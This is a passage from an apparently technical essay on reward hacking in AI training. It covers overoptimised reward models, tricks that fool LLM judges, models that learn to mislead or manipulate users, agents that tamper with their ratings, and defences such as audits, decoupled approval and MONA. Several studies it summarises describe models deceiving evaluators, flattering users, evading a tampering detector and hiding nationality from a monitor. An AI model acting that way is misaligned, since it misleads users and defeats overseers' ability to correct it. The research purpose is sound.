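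Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the effect of selecting actions with ever higher scores depends on the tails of the errors in those scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of actions above a score threshold falls back to the average for all actions as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of actions above the threshold instead grows without limit.

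A KL penalty also fails when scores have heavy tails. If a share 1/t² of an agent's ordinary outputs score above t, one in a million scores above 1,000. An agent that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, for a KL divergence of only 0.08. Producing outputs that score above a million once in every 100,000 outputs also raises the average by at least 10, for a divergence of 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50.

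Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The models were small by current standards. The guarantee for light tails also assumes that error and true value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice.

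If Ĥ runs from 0 to 1, it can overrate an action by at most 1, whereas a reward model trained only on comparisons has no such limit. But Ĥ overrates action E by only 0.80, and that is still enough to change what the agent does.

### What an error is worth under each decision rule

With E available, the weighted sum and the threshold rule give these scores:

| Action | Q | True approval | Ĥ | Q + 5Ĥ | Penalty of 10 below τ = 0.5 |
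|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: delete a shared folder | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10.25 | 0 |
| B: delete files over a year old | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10 | −2 |
| C: list large files and ask | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.75 | 6 |
| D: do nothing | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0 |
| E: lock the folder away | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 14 | 9.5 |

The agent chooses E under both rules. With its true approval of 0.10, E would score 10 under the weighted sum and −0.5 under the threshold, and the agent would ask first in both cases.

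Adjusting the settings hardly helps. Under the weighted sum, the agent prefers E to A once λ is above 0.5 / 0.85, or about 0.6, and prefers C to E only when λ is above 3.5 / 0.05, or 70. Under the logarithmic rule, Q + λ ln Ĥ, it chooses E for any λ between about 0.2 and 65. Under the threshold rule, it chooses E for any τ above 0.05 and up to 0.90. An agent that ranked approval first, with a slack below 0.05, would still ask, but only because C's predicted approval happens to be slightly higher than E's.

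The rules then reward different things. If the agent described the archive in a way that raised Ĥ from 0.90 to 0.99, its weighted sum would rise by 0.45 at λ = 5, although the folder would be no more accessible. Training on such a sum therefore keeps pushing the agent towards whatever the approval model overrates, even when every available action is acceptable.

When actions must pass a threshold on Ĥ, the agent can exploit an error only if it lets a profitable bad action pass, so most errors in Ĥ don't matter. But an agent that searches many actions is likely to find such an error. If Ĥ independently misses 1% of bad actions, an agent that considers 100 profitable bad actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, and it takes the most profitable action that passes.

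Raising the threshold can make this worse. In the earlier example, where the model overrates one action in 1,000 by ten standard deviations, about 4% of the actions that score more than two standard deviations above average are overrated, compared with about 97% of those that score more than four above.

### Measured exploitation of reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this exploitation in 2022, with language models of the GPT-3 generation. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and checked how the large model scored the results.

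The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain followed

picking the best of n answers: d × (b − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (b − c × ln d)

where b and c are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = b/2c and is gone by d = b/c. Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute part of the shortfall in b to ordinary noise, and most of c to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller c. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

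These curves show only the model's error. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers' judgements can also differ from what people actually want, which their setup leaves out.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

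where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 calculation. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the agent can do no better than pick the best of those. Returns therefore diminish quickly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 37%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

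Agents also exploit approval models trained on human labels. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), simulated robots plan by searching for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. The planner starts with a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, generates 256 random variations of it, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(score/η), so lowering the temperature η makes the search favour high scores more strongly.

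In one task, a robot had to open a drawer. One of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs of video clips without knowing the true ranking, and agreed with it on 97.6% of the pairs he did not call a tie. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, and the planner with the gentlest search opened it in all 20. At each temperature of 0.1 or below, where the search was stronger, the planner failed in all 20 runs. Search with the true reward did better than the imitating policy, so the learned reward model caused the failures.

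More labels helped in some tasks. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, hard search became safe in the drawer task, but it still cut the true return from 977 to 319 in a task where the robot slides a plate. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs didn't predict these results, because the planner evaluates plans that such pairs seldom include.

### Measured exploitation of language-model judges

Language models used as judges have cruder weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, marked answers containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time.

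Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, investigated which of a judge's weaknesses a model in training will exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems with another model's verdict as the only reward, and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Their prediction for each kind was

expected rewards per step = answers per step × how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

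In 256 answers, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times. A trick that appears in 0.5% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once, so training should reinforce the first trick sooner.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest product. The trick that fooled the judge most often was the first to spread in only six. Overall accuracy was misleading. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The tricks spread only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

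Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training to get these results. Without that step, the model produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A more capable model might produce them more often or find more effective ones.

The product also suggests a reason to keep an approval model out of training. If Ĥ only screens an agent's actions and the agent never learns from the results, an action that Ĥ wrongly approves doesn't become more common.

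Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. This let them track the score with and without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature.

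On a test of medical answers, training with the ordinary judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge biased towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In another setting, the same bias cut a model's score on following instructions from 33.3 with ordinary training to 23.7, but raised its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that a language model marks, from 8.5 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the marking model had some of the same biases that were planted in the judge.

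### Models that learn to persuade people

Relabelling can correct a model that misjudges people, but not people who are themselves misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid 35 people to check answers in three minutes each, and 10 students to check programs in ten minutes each. The table shows how often these people accepted wrong work:

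| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, model of task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct work barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the student evaluators' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on those programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

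Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in this experiment. In the question task, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other ways of checking.

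They then repeated the training with a newer language model, added reasoning before the answer, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

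The original percentages are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. They better describe cases where neither the agent nor its judge can tell what is right, and training can only make the agent more persuasive. Users who have to approve a command without seeing its effects are in a similar position to that judge.

Feedback from an agent's own users carries a more direct risk. In Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models trained on simulated users' ratings reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Ratings from real users may also have contributed to the flattery OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

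Optimisation against a learned judge can also make models more persuasive with real people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment with 76,977 participants in which further training and prompting increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. The training method used a learned judge to pick the best of several responses. The experiment shows what such selection can achieve when persuasion is the goal, but it does not measure how often selection makes models more persuasive unintentionally.

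### Auditing the actions the agent now prefers

A designer can detect the model's errors by collecting new human labels on the actions the agent currently chooses. If the average prediction for those actions is 0.90 and people approve of only 60% of them, the agent is exploiting Ĥ, however accurate the model was on its original test set. Repeating this check during training shows when true approval starts to fall while predicted approval still rises.

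Suppose a designer audits 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at p ≈ 1%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still cause nearly 100 failures a day. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without a failure, so random audits are a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

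The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit on the failure rate doubles to 2%. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If auditors caught failures at that rate, 300 clean audits would show only that fewer than about 7% of actions are failures. Auditors therefore need more time and information than the people who supplied the original labels. An auditor may approve of E after reading that the agent "archived the shared folder", but will not after trying to open the archive from another account.

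Random audits can easily miss failures that affect few people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and the agent manipulates them in a tenth of their conversations. The overall rate of manipulation is then 0.2%, and a random audit of 300 conversations has a 55% chance of finding no cases. A designer who suspects a particular group is at risk should sample that group separately.

*CriticHack* (2026), which studies reward models for robots, recommends two checks that don't rely on anyone's opinion: tracking outcomes with measurements that are independent of the reward, and testing reward models on coherent failures, such as a robot that does the right thing to the wrong object. One model in its experiments recognised the task but not which object the instruction named, and neither its overall accuracy nor the robot's success rate revealed this.

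A designer can also look for likely exploits before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting model to measure how often it produced each trick, and separately tested how often the judge accepted each one. This method tests only for tricks that someone has thought to list, and it predicts only the first trick to spread. In several runs, a different trick later replaced the first.

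### Ensembles and cautious estimates

Several approval models, trained separately, will often disagree about an action that one of them overrates. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine such an ensemble:

average: mean of the scores

worst case: lowest score

uncertainty penalty: mean − k × variance of the scores

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose three models score E at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and all of them score C at 0.95. E's average is 0.72, so it still passes a threshold of 0.5. Its worst case is 0.30, which fails, and so does the penalised score of 0.455 at k = 3. In a weighted sum with λ = 5, however, the agent chooses E even when it uses the lowest score, because 9.5 + 1.5 is more than 6 + 4.75. The worst case changes the choice only when λ is above about 5.4.

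Averaging several approval models works well when their errors are independent. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four such models raises the gain in true approval from about 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, the gain cannot exceed about 2.0, however many are averaged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased models, the result approaches the best achievable one at a rate of 1/√n as the number of models n grows, but with a shared bias it approaches the optimum under the biased average.

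Experiments suggest that shared errors are common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles on human preferences and found several kinds of exploitation that the ensembles did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on school maths problems fell.

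A single model can also provide a cautious estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates a lower confidence bound for each candidate's reward and picks the candidate with the highest bound. The loss compared with the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the amount of feedback. But as Eisenstein and colleagues note about methods of this kind, the bound covers only uncertainty from the limited number of labels. If the model represents a locked archive and an ordinary one in the same way, it will assign low uncertainty to both.

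Caution also makes an agent avoid good actions just because they are unfamiliar. If the people who supplied the labels all made the same mistake, every model in the ensemble can learn it, so agreement among the models does not rule out such mistakes.

### Relabelling and retraining

When an audit finds an action like E, designers can add its true label to the data and retrain. The agent may then find the next overrated action, so designers usually repeat the cycle. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add c × d × ln k to the true score. Going from one round to two would add more than twice as much as going from three to four. More rounds don't remove the noise that lowers b.

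Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. In each round, a large reward model, again used in place of people, labelled the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. Pushing optimisation too far made the true score collapse below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design tested.

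Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the newest ones. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest, though with larger reward models, averaging came closer to training on all the labels. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, because a model that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover, even when it later trained against a better one. A designer who finds exploitation should therefore retrain the agent from an earlier version as well as correct Ĥ.

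Bakshi and Bose also found that labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy they tried. This labelling covers the kinds of action that the search prefers.

Repairing known weaknesses is easier than finding all of them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes retrained judges that almost never accept the empty answers listed in the paper. Lyu and colleagues imitated such a repair by blocking one trick with a rule. The agent then learned to exploit another, and they had correctly predicted which one in three of four runs.

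Rewriting a judge's instructions may not help. In Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying wording that the judge favoured. Wahi then spent six rounds trying to bring another judge, which rated code quality, closer to reference labels. Four rounds of refining its criteria didn't help, and the only gain came from giving its output a fixed order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that people had labelled only 15 of the 54 test cases, and that one experiment like this doesn't show that better criteria never help.

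New labels from the same kind of judge also repeat the errors in the old ones. If users approve of E because they misunderstand it, each round of relabelling makes the model predict approval of E more confidently.

### Limits on search

A designer can also reduce exploitation by limiting the agent's search. The disk-space agent would never have chosen E if it could consider only the kinds of action in the approval model's training data and had to ask about anything else. This limit would also make it miss useful actions nobody had thought of.

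One such limit is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found worked much like stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the penalty did not raise the true score, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would raise it by only about 2.3. Neither result helps against heavy-tailed errors, which can let an agent get a high score with almost no divergence.

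Bakshi and Bose derive a limit from the size of the errors themselves. For a planner that assigns weights to N candidate plans, they prove that

guaranteed true gain = gain in predicted score − σ × s

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's error across the candidates, and s measures how uneven the weights are. It is 0 when all plans have equal weight and √(N − 1) when one plan has all of it. For the single best of 256 plans, s is about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, that plan scores about 2.8 standard deviations above average, so the guarantee is positive only if the errors vary less than about 18% as much as the scores. A gentler search can guarantee some gain as long as the errors vary less than the scores do. If they vary more, no search can guarantee anything.

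The planner can therefore stop concentrating its weights at the point where the guarantee is highest. This requires an estimate of σ, which Bakshi and Bose obtain from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates. On the drawer and plate tasks, this stopping rule was the safest remedy they tested, keeping 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return. That is far better than unrestricted search but worse than not searching. The rule also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

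## Keeping the approval signal out of the agent's reach

Besides finding existing errors in its ratings, an agent can cause new ones. Suppose the people who share the computer record their ratings in a file on the disk that the agent is cleaning. The agent could take an action F, which edits the file to make the next rating one point higher. It could also influence the people themselves. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. If the assistant learns to maximise reported satisfaction, it may gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings or has simpler preferences.

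Both are forms of tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the agent's feedback. The incentive to tamper comes from the objective: an objective based on the rating the agent will receive later rewards the agent for anything that raises that rating, even if the work gets no better. A more accurate approval model doesn't remove this incentive, because a manipulated user really will give a high rating, and a perfect model would predict it.

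### Letting the present judge rate the plan

Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one. In the easy version, the agent tries to maximise what its reward function will output, so it gains by rewriting the function. The designer can prevent this by having the agent score its plans with its current function. If that function measures free disk space, a plan to rewrite it scores nothing, because rewriting it frees no space. In the hard version, the score depends on what people want, so the agent can gain by manipulating them. Demski describes approval-directed agents as a way around the hard version, because they seek approval for each action instead of planning to maximise approval overall.

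Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, restates the comparison and points out that the two remedies have the same structure. Each replaces a future evaluator with the present one:

seeking later ratings: choice = argmaxₐ [rating the judge will give after a]

consulting the present judge: choice = argmaxₐ [rating the judge would give a now]

Suppose the owner of the computer would rate F at 0.05. An agent that seeks later ratings expects 1.05 from F and 0.95 from asking first, so it edits the file. An agent that consults the present judge scores F at 0.05, so it asks first. It also rejects a plan to brainwash the owner. The brainwashed owner would approve of the plan, but the agent consults the owner as he or she is today.

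Byrnes takes two difficulties from Demski. One is that a real person cannot evaluate every plan the agent considers. A human being considers several plans a second, and a useful number of AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent therefore has to consult a learned substitute, Ĥ, which could overrate plans for manipulation.

Ĥ may also have learned to predict the number in the ratings file rather than what the owner thinks. If nobody had edited the file when the designer collected the training data, both hypotheses fit that data equally well, but they lead to opposite verdicts on F. Demski describes a similar problem for a system that learns from labelled examples what building a bridge means. The hypothesis that a bridge is whatever people labelled as one fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning. Extra counterexamples can't rule it out, because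 nobody can label the same example both ways. Demski tentatively suggests having people classify made-up cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The disk-space designer could likewise ask the owner to rate a written description of F before any agent has carried F out.

The other difficulty, which Christiano conceded, is that the judge has to understand an idea well enough to rate it before anyone has tried it. If an AI inventing nanotechnology considers exploring a physical process that no living person has heard of, a model of a present-day supervisor has no basis for rating it.

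One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, since the agent must have built any new concept out of older ones. This might let the supervisor assess more, but its judgment would also depend on the agent's own account. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that training an agent to convince a judge who can't check the facts makes it more persuasive but no more accurate.

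### Human pride as an example

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building approval-directed agents would work for very capable systems, but thinks human behaviour shows that the idea itself can work. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could later get it from the real Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while still considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh judging it. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan feels bad and Alex tends to drop it.

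Byrnes attributes the feeling to Approval Reward, his name for a hypothesised part of the brain's inborn reward system that makes it pleasant to think of oneself as someone an admired person would approve of. In his account, people who take pride in their honesty are often honest even when nobody will find out.

In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts how widely the example applies. Dai asks whether the cleverest people choose mathematics over philosophy and long-term strategy because others can check mathematical results. If so, people share approval-directed agents' trouble with work that their judges can't assess, and aren't evidence that anyone can overcome it. Dai knows of nobody in philosophy or long-term strategy who works mainly for the approval of an imagined figure. There is also no feedback to correct an imagined judge whose approval drifts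 away from what is good. And people may behave well partly because their intelligence is limited. A developer could limit an AI in the same way, but somebody else would copy the design and remove the limit.

Byrnes replies that it doesn't matter what people mainly do. If a few people sometimes act on their self-image while certain that the people they care about most will despise them for it, then a brain can work that way, and researchers can study how. He offers no plan for building such a system and says he doesn't know whether one exists.

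The example therefore shows only that an agent can have great general intelligence and still judge its plans by a learned model of someone else's standards. It gives little evidence of how reliably that judgment restrains the agent. Byrnes grants that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweigh the discomfort. In a weighted sum, this happens when the plan's value Q is large enough to outweigh the approval term weighted by λ. Another commenter notes that an AI might come to care about the approval of its own copies instead of people's.

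### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues look for a training method that removes the incentive to tamper even if the agent can reach the ratings. In the version they start with, the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a rating before acting. F would get the supervisor's honest rating of 0.05, because the file is still intact when the supervisor enters it. This version is impractical because a person would have to respond at every step.

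Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. In ordinary training the agent is rated on the action it carries out, so a tampered rating always rewards the action that did the tampering. With independent draws, the tampered rating instead rewards whichever action the agent asked about.

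Suppose the agent carries out F 10% of the time, and each edit adds one point to the next rating. The average recorded ratings are:

| Action | Honest rating | Recorded, asking about the executed action | Recorded, asking about an independent action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C: list large files and ask | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| D: do nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| F: edit the ratings file | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

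Independent questions raise every average by the same 0.10, so C stays on top.

The general argument uses the policy gradient, a standard way to train a policy by adjusting its parameters, θ, in the direction that makes well-rated actions more likely. Let H(s,k) be the honest rating of k, and let c(s′) be the amount that tampering adds in the situation s′ that follows the executed action. The update is

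θ ← θ + step size × [H(s,k) + c(s′)] × ∇ ln π(k|s)

where ∇ ln π(k|s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since c(s′) depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a, the average effect of the tampering is a product:

average of c(s′) × average of ∇ ln π(k|s)

The second factor equals Σ_k π(k|s) ∇ ln π(k|s), which is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly what it would have learned from honest ratings.

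Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of Q-learning. They show that the difference between the learned values of any two actions converges to the difference in honest approval. This version needs a correction that makes smaller updates for actions the agent asks about often. Without it, tampering would affect the learned values of those actions more, and the agent can still end up tampering.

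The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own ratings. If F added a bonus b only to its own ratings, its average rating would be 0.05 + p × b, where p is how often the agent carries out F. With b = 1, F is rated above asking first only when p is above 0.90. With b = 10, p only has to be above 0.09. Once F is rated higher, training makes it more frequent still. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work. A designer can keep b small by rejecting any rating outside the normal range.

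The method also assumes that supervisors rate actions accurately, which is harder with decoupling because they have to judge an action without seeing it carried out.

### The apple-collecting experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulated world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes its own feedback. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

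| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental moves. Decoupling brought one agent down to that rate and the other to twice that rate.

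However, the approval agents without decoupling already showed most of the reduction in tampering. All four approval agents tried to maximise only the current rating, while the ordinary agent planned ahead. Those without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when their normal route led past one. So the benefit of decoupling depends on how often an agent's work gives it chances to tamper. An agent that edits files on the machine that stores its ratings would have such chances constantly.

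The approval agents also had an excellent supervisor, a network that the researchers had trained on the true reward. The experiment therefore tests how well the supervisor's ratings are protected, not how good they are. It took about 100 million steps, and each result is an average over two runs.

The tampering detector, a trained network, missed none of the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. Uesato and colleagues then trained an agent with a penalty based on the detector's estimate, and ended the episode whenever that estimate rose above 0.5. This agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The same penalty lowered tampering from 6% to 2% in the agent whose reward was out of reach. Detection therefore works better as a supplement when an agent has no incentive to tamper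 than as a defence when it does.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues built MONA on short-sightedness without decoupling, and tested it on language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose

argmaxₐ [r(s,a) + Ĥ(s,a) + expected later rewards and approval]

and MONA drops the last term, which leaves the overseer's forecast, Ĥ, as the agent's only source of foresight.

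Suppose the disk-space agent, which puts a weight of 5 on approval, describes the shared folder to the owner before acting. The owner rates an honest description 0.95 and gives 0.90 to a slanted one that implies the folder is abandoned. After the honest description, the owner would rate deletion 0.05, and the agent does best by asking first. After the slanted one, the owner would rate deletion 0.90.

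| First step | Score for the description | Best score at the next step | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest description | 4.75 | 10.75 (ask first) | 15.5 |
| Slanted description | 4.5 | 14.5 (delete) | 19.0 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted description because it has the higher total, but MONA uses only the score for the description itself, so the agent writes the honest one.

Farquhar and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to something it is rewarded for in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later situations, which affect later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control both. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward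 and approval, so the agent has no incentive to control later situations, rewards or ratings. It still has an incentive to influence the current rating, for instance by making the action look more promising than it is.

The theorem is about the agent's incentives and doesn't guarantee how it will behave. If the owner rated the slanted description 0.96 because it was shorter, a MONA agent would write it too, and would delete the folder at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can carry out the first half of a cheat by accident in this way, but they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for cheats.

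### Results in three test environments

In test-driven development, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An automatic judge checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for code to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using the already sorted list 1 to 5, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests.

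Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. Two features of the set-up made cheating more likely or easier to see. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer. They also penalised long code, which favoured the trivial answer.

Another environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and wrong ones scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training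 exceeded this without alerting the monitor by learning to describe applicants of one nationality in a more doubtful tone. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and switching the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the outcome was much the same. The monitor's rating therefore contributed little here, and the benefit came from optimising one step at a time.

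Camera Dropbox is a small grid on which the agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, but the designer wants only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA even corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

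Farquhar and colleagues also used this environment to test settings between the two methods. The agent blocked the camera more often as it optimised over more steps. When they added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed to look further ahead to finish the task. With moderate noise, some intermediate horizon still gave good results without cheating, but a designer who can't detect cheating would have trouble finding that horizon.

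### Where the incentive comes back

MONA doesn't help if a single action is enough to cheat. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. A chatbot also needs only one response to flatter its user. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. An overseer who approves the disk-space agent's commands one at a time would meet this standard, but one who approves a 500-line script that runs as a single action might not.

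The incentive also returns if approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent still optimised a single step, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would infer the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval by how much each relies on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent most. They expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful a step will be to the agent, without seeing what it does next. Overseers could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the cheating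 without knowing it. The method that relies most on outcomes is to wait for the real result and pass it back as approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

This conflicts with advice for making approval data more accurate, because people often judge better once they can check the result. A designer can still use outcomes to audit the agent. But an approval model retrained on outcomes may learn, much as the traders would, that slanted summaries tend to precede high scores, and begin to predict approval for them.

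### Replacing the oracle with a learned model

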